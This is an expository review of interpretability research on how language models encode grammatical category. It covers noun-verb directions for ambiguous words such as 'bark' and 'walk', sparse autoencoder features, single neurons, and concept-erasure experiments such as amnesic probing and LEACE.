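"Bark" allows a crossed design within a single spelling. This avoids a weakness in Ma and colleagues' comparison of same-category and different-category homonyms, which set one list of words against another. Let $m_{DN}$, $m_{DV}$ and $m_{TN}$ be the average vectors of the dog noun ("a loud bark"), the dog verb ("dogs bark") and the tree noun ("rough bark"). Two distances matter most:

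$$d_{\text{category}} = \lVert m_{DN} - m_{DV} \rVert, \qquad d_{\text{meaning}} = \lVert m_{DN} - m_{TN} \rVert$$

If category dominates, the two nouns lie closer together than the two uses of "dog", so $d_{\text{meaning}}$ is smaller than $d_{\text{category}}$. If meaning dominates, the reverse is true. The distance between the verb "dog" and the noun "tree", which differ in both category and meaning, shows whether the model represents the two differences in perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, it does if, for example, the other two distances are 3 and 4 and this one is 5.

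All three groups should be the same size. If the verb *dog* were much rarer than the two nouns, chance alone would make $d_{\text{category}}$ too large.

In natural text, adjacent words could produce either outcome. The two nouns often follow "the", and the two dog uses often have "dog" nearby. Short sentence frames can separate these explanations:

| Use of "bark" | Previous word differs by category | Previous word is always "that" |
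|---|---|---|
| Dog, noun | We mimicked the bark | We mimicked that bark |
| Dog, verb | We heard them bark | Avoid dogs that bark |
| Tree, noun | We peeled the bark | We peeled that bark |

"Bark" is the fourth word in every sentence. If the two nouns are closer together with the frames in the middle column but not with those on the right, the article is the likely reason. If they are closer with both, the form of the previous word can't be the whole explanation. Each frame needs dozens of versions with different verbs, because otherwise two uses may be close only because both follow "mimicked". The choice of verb also matters for left-to-right models, which compute the vector for "bark" without using the words after it. "We heard that bark" would be a bad frame for the dog noun, since it could continue "is good for roses".

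"Bark" has no common verb for the tree meaning, so the design can't show whether category makes the same difference to both meanings. Using "ring" would fix this, because it has a noun and a verb for each of two meanings. "The ring of a bell" and "they ring the bell" share one meaning, and "a ring of trees" and "trees ring the lake" share the other.

The noun and verb "walk" differ in category but hardly in meaning. We can compare the distance between their average vectors with a baseline, such as the distance between the averages of two random halves of the nouns. If the noun-verb distance is no larger than the baseline, category makes little difference to where the uses of "walk" lie, whatever the plot of "bark" looks like.

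### Groups that shade into each other

All of this assumes that a word's uses form groups. Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, tested that assumption on last-layer BERT vectors, with dictionary senses from SemCor as labels. They reduced the vectors with PCA and trained a linear classifier to distinguish a word's two most common senses. Its accuracy was 80 per cent with 20 components and 89 per cent with 100, averaged over only three words ("was", "one" and "is").

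None of the clustering algorithms they tried found distinct groups with default settings. After 300 rounds of tuning for each, the best scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement with the dictionary senses and 1 means a perfect match. They had wanted at least 0.7. They also plotted uses of "run", with nouns and verbs in different colours, and cite the PCA plot as a counterexample to the idea that BERT clearly separates a word's uses. They conclude that senses form "seamless structures, tightly coupled with sentiment and syntax".

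The linear classifier and the clustering results are compatible, because a flat boundary can separate most examples of two senses even when the points form a continuous cloud with no gap. The same could be true of nouns and verbs. However, these results come from the last layer, where Coenen and colleagues had found less distinct groups than in the middle layers.

The evidence about sentiment is weaker. For "arms", the best algorithm found one group about weapons and three others, which Yenicelik and colleagues describe as a person's arms in scared, loving and confident contexts. But their example from the "confident" group is about the robotic arms of a space shuttle, so topic would explain that group at least as well as sentiment.

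### How far syntax and meaning come apart

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to separate grammar from meaning in whole sentences, mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a left-to-right model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 short sentences and gave each one a "syntax twin", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also gave each sentence a paraphrase with a different structure.

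They measured the similarity of the two sets by comparing neighbours. If one sentence is the nearest neighbour of another, their twins should also be close to each other compared with the other twins. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

Then they built an average vector for each kind of information. Averaging other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech should cancel their meanings and leave the syntax, $S$. Averaging translations of the sentence into six languages should leave the meaning, $T$. To remove the syntax from a sentence vector $X$, they subtracted the part of $X$ that points along $S$:

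$$X - \frac{X \cdot S}{\lVert S \rVert^2}\, S$$

They removed the meaning in the same way, using $T$. Two probes show the effect. One identified the sequence of parts of speech out of 96 possibilities, and the other checked whether the correct paraphrase was among the three most similar. The figures are for the best layer in each case.

| Removed from the sentence vector | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in top three |
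|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its own meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Its own syntax average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another sequence's syntax average | 0.81 | 0.85 |

By this test, the two kinds of information can be separated well. The neighbour scores are less clear-cut, since removing meaning left the similarity of syntax twins almost intact, but removing syntax clearly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues infer that syntax is more independent of meaning than meaning is of syntax. This asymmetry depends on the measure, however. Removing syntax also made it easier to find the right paraphrase, perhaps because differences in the paraphrases' structure had made them harder to match.

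The scores also varied by layer. With the vectors of the last six tokens placed side by side, syntax twins scored above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers, highest in the middle, and lower again in the last layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, gave broadly similar results, although paraphrase scores peaked much earlier in Gemma.

Much of the similarity behind the high early score for syntax could be there before the model has used any context, because twins have articles and prepositions in the same places and most words have one usual part of speech. The two averages together account for at most about 40 per cent of a vector's squared length in the middle layers, leaving the rest unexplained. Still, the results are a good reason to compare the uses of "bark" at every layer, because category could dominate in the early layers and meaning in the middle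 ones.

### The same direction in another corpus

Even a carefully balanced sample can mislead if it comes from one corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* while studying what single neurons respond to. A neuron here is one coordinate of BERT's last-layer vector for the marker at the start of each sentence. For each neuron they studied, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values.

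For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have formed a convincing but wrong account of the neuron.

Neuron 221 was typical. Annotators agreed that the top sentences shared a pattern for 80 per cent of neurons, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. But they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also found patterns for 82 per cent of random directions in the space, which therefore looked just as meaningful as neurons.

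The main reason is that the datasets occupy different regions of the space. They formed separate groups in a UMAP plot, and a linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction within one dataset will have something in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish a global direction, along which a concept becomes more common everywhere, from a dataset-level direction, along which it becomes more common only in one region. They tested for these by counting how often common words appeared as the value of a neuron rose. The word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, so global directions exist, but most directions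 that look meaningful in one dataset are not global.

They studied sentence vectors, so the figures may not apply to the vectors of single words. But an axis that separates nouns from verbs in 200 uses of "walk" from Wikipedia may likewise be a dataset-level direction.

One check is to fit a probe on one corpus and test it on another that contains both uses, such as film subtitles. If the probe still works, it can't be detecting only genre, because it would then give nearly all the subtitles the same label. If it fails, reading the sentences may show a cause other than the model. In baseball reports, for example, a "walk" is a free pass to first base, a sense that may be missing from the first corpus.

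## Do all words share one noun-verb direction?

A plot of "walk" can't show whether the noun and verb uses of "plant" or "work" separate along the same line. To find out, researchers compare each word's noun-verb difference with the category direction, the average difference between noun vectors and verb vectors across many words. If every word's difference pointed that way, an axis calculated from "plant" and "work" would also separate the noun and verb uses of "walk". The best evidence so far comes from Houghton and colleagues. In their models, words partly share a direction, but most of the difference between a typical word's noun and verb uses is specific to that word.

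### Splitting the average vectors

Let $M_{i,c}$ be the average vector of word $i$ in category $c$, for example "walk" as a verb. Houghton and colleagues write it as a sum of four vectors:

$$M_{i,c} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{i,c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the $M_{i,c}$. The word part, $\alpha_i$, is the average for word $i$ across both categories, minus $\mu$. The category part, $\beta_c$, is the average for category $c$ across all words, minus $\mu$. The interaction, $\gamma_{i,c}$, is the remainder. For "walk" as a verb, it is whatever is particular to that combination, beyond what "walk" and verbs have in general.

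The table works this out for two words in a space of two dimensions, where $\mu$ happens to be (0, 0).

| | Average vector | Word | Category | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "walk", noun | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| "walk", verb | (3, −2) | (3, 0) | (0, −1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| "run", noun | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| "run", verb | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (0, −1.5) | (0, 0.5) |

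The squared lengths in the last three columns add up to 36 for the word, 9 for category and 1 for the interaction. These sum to 46, which is also the total squared length of the average vectors, so the word accounts for 78 per cent of that total, category for 20 per cent and the interaction for 2 per cent.

Subtracting a word's verb average from its noun average removes $\mu$ and $\alpha_i$:

$$M_{i,N} - M_{i,V} = (\beta_N - \beta_V) + (\gamma_{i,N} - \gamma_{i,V})$$

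The first bracket is the category direction, which is the same for every word. The second is the word's departure from it. For "walk" the sum is (0, 3) + (0, 1), and for "run" it is (0, 3) + (0, −1). The noun-verb gaps of both words point in the same direction here, and the interaction arises only because the gap for "walk" is twice as wide. A difference in direction can also produce an interaction. If the noun and verb uses of "run" averaged (−2, 0) and (−4, 0), its gap would be at right angles to that of "walk", and the interaction would be as large as the category part.

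### What six models show

Houghton and colleagues applied this to their 78 word forms in six left-to-right models, three sizes of Pythia and three of OPT-BabyLM. The OPT-BabyLM models were trained on about a hundredth as much text as Pythia.

The averages are noisy because they are based on a median of only 18 uses per word in each category. In the largest Pythia, context accounts for 72 per cent of the variance between single uses. Averaging over 18 uses reduces this to about 72/18, or 4 per cent, which is still more than the 2.4 per cent due to category. An ordinary calculation would count part of this noise as interaction.

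To remove it, they split each word's uses into two halves and calculated every component twice. If the true interaction is $g$ and the halves give $g + e_1$ and $g + e_2$, with independent errors that average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g + e_1)\cdot(g + e_2)\big] = \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The squared length of a single estimate would be too large by the average squared error. They also tried the method on simulated vectors with known components. When there was no interaction, the method gave a false positive in about 6 per cent of runs, close to the intended 5 per cent. This held even when the variance due to context was 50 times the variance between words and categories.

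The next table gives the shares in each model's final layer, after the rescaling that limits rogue dimensions.

| Model | Word | Category | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2% | 6.9% | 9.9% |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0% | 6.4% | 12.6% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8% | 7.7% | 23.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6% | 9.5% | 24.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0% | 8.4% | 24.6% |

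(The paper's main text swaps the ranges for category with those for another comparison, between subjects and objects. Its detailed tables agree with the figures here.)

The interaction is negligible at layer 0, but by the final layer it is larger than the category part in every model. In the largest Pythia model, category accounts for 8.4 of the 33 percentage points that separate nouns from verbs, or about a quarter.

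That fraction, $s$, also gives a rough idea of the angles. If every word's noun-verb difference is equally long, the cosine between a word's difference and the category direction averages $\sqrt{s}$. For the largest Pythia this is 0.50, an angle of 60 degrees, and across the six models the angles run from about 50 to 60 degrees. The differences for any two words would typically be 66 to 76 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in a space of 768 or more dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so the words' differences do partly share a direction, but an axis that fits the difference for "plant" may fit the one for "walk" poorly.

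The word part and the category part hardly overlap. Only 0.35 to 0.67 per cent of the word part lies along the category direction. This is four to eleven times what a random direction would give, but removing the category direction still leaves more than 99 per cent of what distinguishes one word from another. The interaction overlaps more with the other two parts, since 11 to 24 per cent of it lies in the directions they span, against 2 to 6 per cent by chance. The rest lies in other directions, so the words differ in more than the width of their gaps, unlike those in the first example.

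After Houghton and colleagues removed the shared category direction from every vector, their probes for single words still had an average held-out accuracy of 0.90 in the largest BabyLM model and 0.94 in the largest Pythia. A word's noun and verb uses therefore remain easy to tell apart without the shared direction. The paper doesn't report how accurate a probe would be with that direction alone, so the result doesn't show that the direction is useless.

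### What an interaction can consist of

Part of the interaction probably reflects meaning, which differs much more between the noun and verb "ring" than between the noun and verb "walk". The comparison of subjects and objects fits this explanation. Its 49 nouns keep their meaning in both roles, and the interaction was much smaller, about 5 to 9 per cent, close to the share for grammatical role itself. Houghton and colleagues suggest that part of speech may be more closely tied to individual words than grammatical role is. One could test the role of meaning by checking whether words with low ratings in Li and colleagues' list, such as "ring", have larger interactions than words such as "walk".

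The interaction may also hide patterns shared by a group of words. With "hammer" and "brush", the noun names a tool and the verb means using it. With "walk" and "run", the noun names the action. If each group had its own noun-verb direction, the decomposition would assign the difference between the groups to the interaction, even though several words share each direction. Training a probe on "hammer" and testing it on "brush" would reveal such a pattern, which probes trained and tested on one word at a time can't do.

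Some of it could even arise without any special behaviour by particular words. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose that a unit in such a network receives +1 for "walk" and −1 for "run", plus +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb. These inputs simply add up, but the outputs don't:

| | Sum of inputs | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
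| "walk", noun | 2 | 2 |
| "walk", verb | 0 | 0 |
| "run", noun | 0 | 0 |
| "run", verb | −2 | 0 |

The average output is 0.5. Being "walk" adds 0.5 and being a noun adds another 0.5, which predicts 1.5 for "walk" as a noun. The actual output is 2, so the interaction is 0.5, which makes up a third of the total in this example.

Houghton and colleagues looked for this effect in small networks trained on an artificial language of 60 word forms and four categories. They controlled how much the next token depended on the word, the category, the context and the specific pairing of word and category. When the pairing had no influence on the next token, networks with ReLU still had a measurable interaction in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected from false positives. Networks without a non-linear step can't produce an interaction, because they only add and scale their inputs.

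So an interaction alone does not prove that English treats "walk" as a verb in a special way. The size of the interaction is harder to explain this way, since the median was only 0.56 per cent in the widest ReLU networks, compared with 10 to 25 per cent in the language models. A transformer has many non-linear steps and could produce a larger interaction, but the artificial-language results don't show how much larger.

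### One word or many on a PCA plot

The shares so far describe averages, but a PCA plot usually shows single uses, whose vectors vary much more with context. Houghton and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation among single uses each part explains. In the table, context is the variation that the other three parts don't explain. The last column omits the word part because it is constant when every point is a use of the same word.

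| Model | Word | Category | Interaction | Context | Noun-verb difference as a share of variance within one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 36.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 56.4% | 11% |
| BabyLM 350M | 31.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 61.6% | 10% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 69.5% | 6% |
| Pythia 160M | 22.4% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 67.6% | 13% |
| Pythia 410M | 20.3% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 69.1% | 13% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% | 11% |

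For a typical word, then, the line from the noun average to the verb average accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance. This may be enough to put it on one of the first two axes, because the variation due to context can be spread over hundreds of directions. If a plot of "walk" from the largest Pythia shows a gap between nouns and verbs, about three-quarters of its squared width will typically come from the interaction between word and part of speech. The plot therefore mostly shows a difference specific to "walk" rather than one shared across words.

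Pooling many words makes the category harder to see. The interaction points a different way for each word and adds little to any single axis, so the category direction accounts for only 1.5 to 3.1 per cent of the variance, about a quarter of what the noun-verb line accounts for in a plot of one word. Topic, phrasing or the identity of the words can easily take up the first two axes. A pooled plot may therefore show no noun-verb split even when the noun and verb uses of every word in it separate cleanly.

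A better way to look for a shared direction is to plot each word's noun average and verb average after subtracting the midpoint between them. Each word then has two points at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin. In the two-dimensional example, these are (0, 2) and (0, −2) for "walk", and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for "run". In the largest Pythia, the category direction accounts for about a quarter of the variance among such points, apart from sampling noise, so PCA's first axis must account for at least as much. Swapping the labels "noun" and "verb" for any word leaves the set of points unchanged. If nearly all the nouns fall on the same side of the first axis, that can't be because PCA used the labels.

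To test "walk" itself, one can calculate the noun-verb direction from the other 77 words and project every use of "walk" onto it. Because "walk" was not used to calculate this direction, the plot can include all of its uses, even those that a probe would need for training. By the estimate above, the gap between noun and verb uses would be about half as wide as it is along the line between the noun and verb averages for "walk" (64 per cent as wide in the smallest BabyLM model). The two groups could still separate cleanly if the uses vary little in that direction.

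### Looking for a noun feature and a verb feature

Perhaps a model has a separate component that is active on every verb, and averaging only blurs it. Researchers look for such components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a frozen model's vectors from a small number of parts. It approximates each vector $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j f_j$$

The vectors $f_j$, called features or latents, are directions fixed in training, and $b$ is a constant vector. The numbers $z_j$ depend on the input, and nearly all of them are zero for any one token. A feature is active when its $z_j$ is above zero. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name.

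Bondielli and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. They ran it on English texts in which each word has one of the 17 Universal Dependencies tags. For each tag, they trained a linear probe on the features and ranked those that counted in favour of the tag. They then kept just enough of the top features for at least one to be active on 95 per cent of the words with that tag. Nouns needed 34 features, and verbs about 50. The 17 groups contained 498 different features, 12 per cent of which belonged to more than one group.

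A classifier using only the 498 features tagged held-out text with an accuracy of 0.89. Accuracy fell to 0.69 when the team replaced half of the features with random ones, and to about 0.24 when they replaced all of them.

No feature matched a category one to one. One verb feature had a much larger weight in the probe than any other, but covering verbs still took dozens of features. On held-out text, at least one verb feature was active on 95 per cent of verbs, but a typical verb also activated features from the groups for about two other tags. Words such as "drink" activated features from both the noun and verb groups.

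We would expect this overlap if some features respond to the word "drink" in any use. Such a feature can help a probe find verbs simply because the word is often a verb. To test whether words share a noun-verb direction, it would be more useful to list only the features that are active on "to drink" and inactive on "the drink", then check whether the same features distinguish "to walk" from "the walk". Bondielli and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and the nouns and verbs in their specially written sentences were mostly different words ("I see the dog", "I walk").

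To check whether the probe had memorised words, Bondielli and colleagues gave every word a random tag. The probe's accuracy was 0.54 on the random tags and 0.88 on the real ones. Its F score, averaged over the 17 tags, was 0.42 on random tags and 0.78 on real ones. (The 0.78 comes from the paper's table. The text gives 0.97, but only 0.78 fits the gap of 34 to 37 points that the text reports.) The researchers conclude that a word's identity plays a minor role.

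Their other baseline makes this doubtful, since a probe on the layer-0 embeddings did as well as the one on the sparse features. A probe on the full layer-30 vectors scored 0.92, so context added only four points on ordinary text, and the sparse features showed none of that gain. Real tags would be easier to learn than random ones even if the probe used only word identity, because nouns tend to have similar embeddings. The probe can therefore learn one rule for many nouns, whereas it has to memorise random tags word by word.

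The number of features also depends partly on how many different words a category has. Bondielli and colleagues note that a few features for specific words could cover a small category such as determiners ("the", "a"), even if no feature represents determiners in general. The total does seem stable across layers, with 530 features at layer 2 and 501 at layer 15. The groups were about twice as specific to their categories at layers 15 and 30 as at layer 2, which fits the idea that context sharpens the categories after the first few layers.

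If a sparse autoencoder has no single verb feature, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks a shared verb direction. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing a vector with few active features, which favors one feature for "walk as a verb" over two separate features for "walk" and "verb". The autoencoder may therefore split a verb direction that words share in the model into many word-specific features.

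### Single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that a second network is unnecessary because the model's own neurons are easier to understand than people had thought. A neuron here is one unit in the small network that follows attention in each layer. It computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the token's vector. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, "neuron" instead meant a coordinate of the output vector. The older view was that many neurons respond to unrelated things, and Anthropic (2023) gave this as a reason for using sparse autoencoders. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

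Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related functions. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on the thresholds chosen. A follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single function or one that clearly dominates, though some do mix several.

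Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to unrelated inputs but adds the same name, "John", for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

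None of these findings comes from a test of grammatical categories. Cammarata's examples include neurons for the Titanic and for the letters "diy", and Shone and Dunlap tested output concepts, the consistency of neurons across layers, and the recall of facts. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, words might not share a noun-verb direction. For example, a neuron that is active only on "walk" after "to" would be easy to interpret, but it would contribute only to the interaction.

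*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. It also describes single neurons that respond to plural nouns in several languages. These are promising signs that some grammatical information is general, but grammatical number is a different property from part of speech.

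The most direct test is in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025), which identifies sets of neurons in Llama 3 whose activations predict the part of speech of the next word. In "they walk home", the activations at "they" would predict that a verb is likely to follow. Predicting a verb is different from marking "walk" as a verb once it has appeared. And because the prediction uses a whole set of neurons, it doesn't show that any one of them represents verbs.

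*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also found an overlap between learned features and neurons. It studied transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to imitate the small network in a layer. Many of their features closely matched single neurons, while much of the rest changed when training started from a different random seed. If sparse autoencoders behave similarly, another training run on Llama-3-8B could give a different set of 498 features, and it would be worth checking which of the original features reappear.

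Working with neurons directly avoids that problem but may require long lists of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. A search for verb neurons in a large model would therefore have to start from many candidates. It could record which neurons' activations differ most between noun and verb uses of "walk", repeat this for the other 77 words, and count how often the same neurons come up. A neuron that switched on for the verb use of most words would add the same vector each time, contributing directly to a shared direction.

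## Does the model use the difference?

Even if a probe can be used to identify "walk" as a noun or a verb from its vectors, the model may not use that difference in its predictions. To test whether it does, a researcher edits the vectors to remove or reverse the difference, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the predictions change more than they do after an unrelated edit of the same size.

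Let $h$ be the vector at "walk" in some layer, $\mu$ the average vector, and $d$ the category direction, scaled to length 1. Removal gives every use the same position along $d$ and keeps everything at right angles to it:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

A shift adds a multiple of the direction instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\, d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance from the noun average to the verb average along $d$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves an average noun use to the position of an average verb use. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies both edits to the direction a model uses to identify the language it is working in, and compares each shift with random shifts of the same length. Suppose a left-to-right model gives "home" a probability of 0.01 after "a long walk". If shifting "walk" towards the verbs raises this to 0.06, while a hundred random shifts leave it between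 0.008 and 0.013, the predictions depend on $d$.

### How to remove a category

Category may affect many directions at once. *Null It Out* (2020) finds them with probes. It trains a linear probe with weights $w_1$ and projects every vector onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors that $w_1$ maps to zero. A new probe can often still find the category in what remains, so the method repeats the step until no probe beats always guessing the most common label. For two categories, the whole edit is

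$$P = P_m \cdots P_2 P_1, \qquad P_i = I - \frac{w_i w_i^{\top}}{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}$$

To see why one round isn't enough, take vectors with two coordinates. Verbs average (1, 1), nouns average (−1, −1), and the two are equally common. Within each category the coordinates vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. The best flat boundary relies mainly on the less noisy first coordinate, so $w_1$ points along (4, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the direction (−1, 4). The averages are still about 1.5 apart along it, so a second probe would get about 65 per cent of uses right. A second round removes this direction too, leaving nothing for a probe to use.

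*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead removes the direction of the line joining the two averages, here (1, 1). One step is enough, because the averages then coincide. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the vectors if, and only if, every category has the same average. The "if" half of the proof is short. The usual training penalties are convex in the probe's score, so the average penalty over all the nouns is at least the penalty for the average noun vector, and likewise for verbs. If the two averages are equal, they get the same score, and a probe that gave every word that score would do at least as well.

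Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W (x - \mu)$$

$W$ whitens the vectors, so that they vary equally in all directions. $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ picks out the directions in which the whitened vectors vary together with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. With two categories, $\delta$ for the difference between their averages and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this simplifies to

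$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

LEACE therefore moves each vector parallel to the line between the averages, by an amount that depends on a linear score. In the example, it subtracts $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$ from both coordinates, which moves both averages to (0, 0). The mean squared change is 3.6. It is 4.5 for removing the line between the averages and 7 for two rounds of null-space projection.

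### The first test on part of speech

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used null-space projection in *Amnesic Probing* to remove part-of-speech information from the last layer of the small BERT. BERT's output step then predicted the word at each position, once with the word visible in the input and once with a mask marker in its place.

The experiment had two controls. The first removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second gave the correct tag back, as a learned vector of 32 numbers, and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovers with the second control, the missing tag can account for the drop in accuracy.

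| Edit to BERT's last layer | Accuracy, word visible | Accuracy, word masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 57.0% |
| 12 broad tags removed | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| As many random directions removed | 89.7% | 54.6% |
| Broad tags removed, then given back | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| 45 fine tags removed | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| As many random directions removed | 56.5% | 24.7% |
| Fine tags removed, then given back | 92.7% | 59.5% |

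Removing part of speech lowered accuracy far more than the random edits did. But the second control, giving back the tag, is too easy to pass. It often raised accuracy above that of the unedited model, partly because the output step had extra training and partly because the correct tag helps predict a hidden word regardless of what the edit removed.

The losses on masked words also varied widely by part of speech. Removing the broad tags cut accuracy from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners and from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns and from 47 to 35 per cent on verbs. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and".

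Elazar and colleagues then removed single distinctions. Accuracy on masked words fell from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent without the distinction between nouns and all other words, and to 55.6 without the one between verbs and all other words. Random edits gave 56.1 to 56.5, so each distinction accounted for less than a point. These tiny effects are the study's closest evidence on the question about "walk". But after the noun edit, verbs could still be distinguished from other words, so BERT could still have told most nouns from verbs. The score also counts every word in the text, most of which may not depend on this distinction.

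### Repeats with smaller edits

Erasing the broad tags removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions (counting each removed direction once), which is a lot for twelve labels. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the word visible, the unedited model again scored 94.1 per cent.

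| Method | Broad tags removed | Random control | Fine tags removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | 73.0% | 90.2% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 86.9% | 94.1% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Removing the broad tags with LEACE lowers BERT's accuracy by 4 points, compared with 32 in the first test. On masked words, removing the broad tags lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, and removing the fine tags lowers it by 19. BERT does use part of speech, but much less than the first test suggested.

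In the null-space experiment on fine tags, the random edit surprisingly did more harm than the targeted one, probably because it removed more dimensions. It removed 765 random directions, which left only about 3 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The directions that the probes found overlapped heavily, so in the masked version, removing 900 of them eliminated only 440 dimensions.

LEACE, by contrast, changed the vectors more than the random edit did. After LEACE removed the broad tags, the masked vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.99 after the random edit. Two edits that remove the same number of directions can differ in size, and a random edit as large as LEACE's might have hurt performance more than the one in the table.

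Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke down the accuracy losses by category. LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points, left it unchanged on verbs, and raised it slightly on nouns. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 117 nouns and 52 verbs, so the test could have missed a small effect on either.

*LEACE* reports a similar test that edits one layer of BERT at a time, with the words visible. Removing part-of-speech information had a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found that layer 11 was the most important for visible words, but that layers 3 and 12 were for masked words. The layer whose plot shows parts of speech most clearly is not necessarily the one that predictions depend on most.

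### Left-to-right models

*LEACE* also removes part of speech from every layer of Pythia and the first LLaMA models. It fits the edits in layer order, because each one changes the vectors that reach the next layer. The table gives the prediction penalty in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | Unedited | Random edit | Part of speech removed | Token frequencies only |
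|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The paper calls this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. But Pythia 12B's result here is worse than that of token frequencies, which suggests that the model lost more than part-of-speech information. A model that had lost only that information should still do better than token frequencies.

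These models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same test for part of speech on Llama 3, Qwen 3 or anything newer. Recent experiments of this kind concern other aspects of grammar. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou (2026) edited verb bias, a verb's tendency to occur with particular sentence structures, in the models' vectors. The models' later choice of structure shifted accordingly. The same vectors contained error signals that could have driven learning from context, but the models didn't use them when producing text.

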